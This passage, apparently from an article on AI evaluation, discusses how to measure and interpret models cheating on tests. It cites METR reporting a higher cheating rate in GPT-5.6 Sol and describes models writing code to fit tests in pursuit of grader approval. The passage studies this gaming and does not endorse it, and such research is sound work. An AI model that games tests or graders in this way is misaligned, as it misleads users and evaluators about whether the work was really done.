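A simpler measurement is how often a system misbehaves. Højmark and colleagues cite METR, which evaluates AI models and detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

Differences in cheating rates matter when choosing a model, but they don't show which model is more motivated to cheat. A cheating rate is the share of runs in which a model finds a way to cheat, multiplied by the chance that it then uses it. For example, a hypothetical rate of 8% could come from a model that finds a way in 80% of runs and uses it in 10% of those, or from one that finds a way in 10% of runs and uses it in 80% of those. The second model might cheat much more often if it became better at finding opportunities.

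How often a model uses a shortcut can have more than one explanation. A model that writes code to fit the tests may be seeking the grader's approval, or it may have concluded that the user wants the tests to pass. Similarly, a model that seldom cheats may care about the task, or it may care about the grader and expect it to notice cheating. The behavior of the CoinRun agent that collected 59% of the coins was ambiguous in the same way.

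To learn about the motive, a tester could keep the scenarios and opportunities fixed and change what the model believes the grader rewards, while making clear to the model what the user wants. If the model truly absorbed the belief that the grader penalised cheating, and cheated just as often, this would count against grader-seeking whether its rate of cheating was high or low.
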